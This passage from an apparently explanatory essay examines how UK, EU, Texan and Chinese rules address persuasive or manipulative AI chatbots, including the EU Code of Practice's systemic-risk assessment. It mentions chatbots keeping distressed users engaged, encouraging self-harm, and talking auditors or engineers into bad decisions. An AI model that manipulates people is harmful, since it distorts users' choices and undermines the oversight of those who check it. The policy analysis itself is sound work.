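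British law forbids businesses from paying for editorial coverage of a product without making the payment clear. But Dzhingarov (2026) points out in *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI* that an AI assistant may reuse the text of a paid-for article without the label above its headline. Customers may then not learn about the sponsor, even if the advertiser, the publisher and the assistant's maker all followed the rules. Dzhingarov wants the British competition and consumer regulator to consider requiring machine-readable labels. These would help only if assistants passed the information on, and judging by the evidence from the bookshop, a sponsorship label alone might not change many decisions.

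The directive doesn't cover political claims, where a rule against falsehood might have the largest effect. A legislator could require political chatbots to include the truthfulness instruction that weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories, without asking an official to judge individual claims. But chatbots could still use suggestive facts, and a regulator would need a way to check that operators used the instruction.

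Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. Online platforms are services, such as social networks and marketplaces, that publish their users' content. A chatbot that answers one person privately doesn't clearly qualify. The article doesn't apply to practices covered by the consumer directive or data protection law, which excludes most sales practices.

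Even on a social network, Article 25 applies more clearly to buttons and menus than to arguments. It could cover an interface that makes it hard to leave a conversation, but may not cover what the chatbot writes. The largest platforms have a broader duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms. If one of them built a persuasive assistant into its network, that assessment might have to cover the assistant's influence on users.

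### Harm and dependence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. An earlier bill by the same legislator had followed the EU's wording on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. The law that passed applies whatever technique the system uses, so it would cover a chatbot that argued for suicide openly, with accurate statements and at an ordinary pace.

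The Texas prohibition covers persuasion that people are aware of, but only for a few outcomes. It doesn't protect someone whom a chatbot talks into handing over their savings, because that person hasn't committed a crime or injured anyone. It also requires intent, whereas Article 5 covers effects that nobody intended. If a companion chatbot drifted into encouraging a distressed user to die, Texas would find it hard to bring a case unless it could show that someone intended that result. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

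Researchers can't ethically test such cases, so the law's value depends less on measured persuasion effects than on how severe the listed harms are.

The Cyberspace Administration of China addressed dependence more directly in draft rules published in December 2025. The rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. They would forbid providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and from leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". Providers would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily.

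The requirement to let people leave would affect the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because a provider could not try to keep users talking after they ask to stop. Unlike Article 5, the requirement could apply even to a single manipulative reply.

The two-hour reminder would do little about persuasion, since the conversations that changed people's opinions and donations rarely lasted more than 15 minutes. The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions is broad enough to cover much more, but the authorities decide what counts as unreasonable. In a country where the state also controls political speech, officials could easily use that power to punish providers whose chatbots make arguments they dislike.

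### What the model is able to do

All of these rules concern systems already in use. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers evaluate what a model can do before they release it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply, and those who don't sign must show it by other means.

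Signatories to the Code must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

This definition lists persuasion alongside deception, so a signatory can't ignore a model's ability to change minds just because its claims are accurate. The reference to high-stakes decision-makers could also cover an auditor or engineer whom a model talks into a bad decision, which is close to what AI safety researchers fear and which few legal texts address.

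A signatory has to work through several steps for each risk:

1. Gather what is known about the risk and test the model's relevant abilities.
2. Work out how those abilities could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the result with criteria that it set in advance, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. Add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is not acceptable.
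5. Report the assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keep watching for problems after release.

Article 5 makes a certain kind of influence unlawful, and an authority can punish a company that uses it, whereas under the Code nothing a chatbot says to a user is a violation in itself. A developer could find that its model persuades better than any human, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release it, provided that it did the assessment properly and its reasons held up. However, the AI Office can question that judgement before anyone has been harmed.

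Whether the Code reduces persuasion depends on the criteria that developers set, and Google's and OpenAI's approaches to manipulation are still tentative. The experiments offer some possible measures, such as how much more persuasive a model is than expert humans, or how much its effect drops when people learn its instructions. But no experiment has shown how large an effect would make a model dangerous, because that depends on how many people the model reaches and what it persuades them to do.

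Small models are another gap in these rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, far more than a model that runs on a laptop needs. A campaign or a fraudster could make a small open model more persuasive by adding a reward model, and the Code's assessment would not apply to them.

### Limiting volume

No known law limits how much or how fast an AI system may write, although the number of claims a persuader makes is one of the best predictors of how much it persuades people. Results from the slowed AI suggest that strict limits on both would reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness to that of an expert human, but not below it.

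A limit on length alone might achieve nothing, since the brief chatbot in *Just the Facts* did at least as well as the standard one. Nobody has tested the delay without the shorter messages, so it's unclear whether waiting matters by itself or mainly gives people time to think of objections.

A speed limit would make assistants much less useful. At the slowed AI's pace of 55 words every 92 seconds, a 1,500-word draft would take about 42 minutes. Programmers, translators and people asking about a medical diagnosis want long answers quickly, and most of them aren't being persuaded of anything. The limit would also slow chatbots that correct false beliefs.

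A legislator could apply the speed limit only to chatbots that try to persuade people, but would then need a way to identify them. An authority that could identify them could instead require them to disclose their instructions. Disclosure reduced the effect by about as much as anyone could expect from a speed limit, and people could still read as many arguments as they liked. Neither rule would stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer and ignores the law.

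### How Article 5 itself can change

In its first annual review of the prohibited practices, the European Commission set two conditions for considering a new ban. A new or emerging AI practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without being covered by the existing bans, and other EU laws must not fill the gap.

The second condition makes a new ban on persuasion less likely. Consumer law covers deceptive selling, the political advertising rules cover some campaigning, and Article 50 covers undisclosed chatbots. The Commission can cite each of these as a reason to consider the gap partly closed, even if the experiments suggest that the rule has little effect. The next review is due in 2026, and the Commission plans to examine how the AI Act works with these other laws.

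Legislators have already closed the one gap that the first review identified, which concerned nudification apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission submitted its report on 20 May 2026, and the EU's legislators signed a law with the new bans on 8 July. They could act within seven weeks because they were already negotiating a bill, proposed in November 2025, to simplify the AI Act.

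The amendment avoids most of the conditions that limit the ban on manipulation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an authority doesn't have to show a distorted decision or significant harm. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. It therefore can't avoid liability by saying that users misused a general-purpose image generator. Deployers are liable only if they use a system to make such images.

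A stronger rule against manipulation could use this structure. It would make a provider liable, regardless of the harm that followed, if its chatbot foreseeably and repeatedly manipulated people and the provider hadn't taken adequate precautions. This would help with the companion apps and the bookselling chatbots, where the manipulation is systematic but each victim loses little.

But the structure works for nude images partly because anyone can see whether a picture shows a naked person, and the question of consent is clear even when the answer may be disputed. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and existing software that looks for it in conversations couldn't predict how far people's beliefs moved. The European Union also justified the new bans' interference with freedom of expression on the grounds that they were closely tailored, for example by covering only realistic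 depictions of identifiable people. A ban on foreseeable manipulation without a harm threshold would be much harder to tailor.

Two other parts of the AI Act may be easier to change. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law if they fall within one of the list's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Elections belong to one of those areas, so the Commission could add particular kinds of political persuasion that the current wording does not cover. Under Article 112, it must report by 2 August 2028 on whether to change the list of systems that need extra transparency under Article 50. That report would be an obvious place to propose that persuasive chatbots disclose their instructions.
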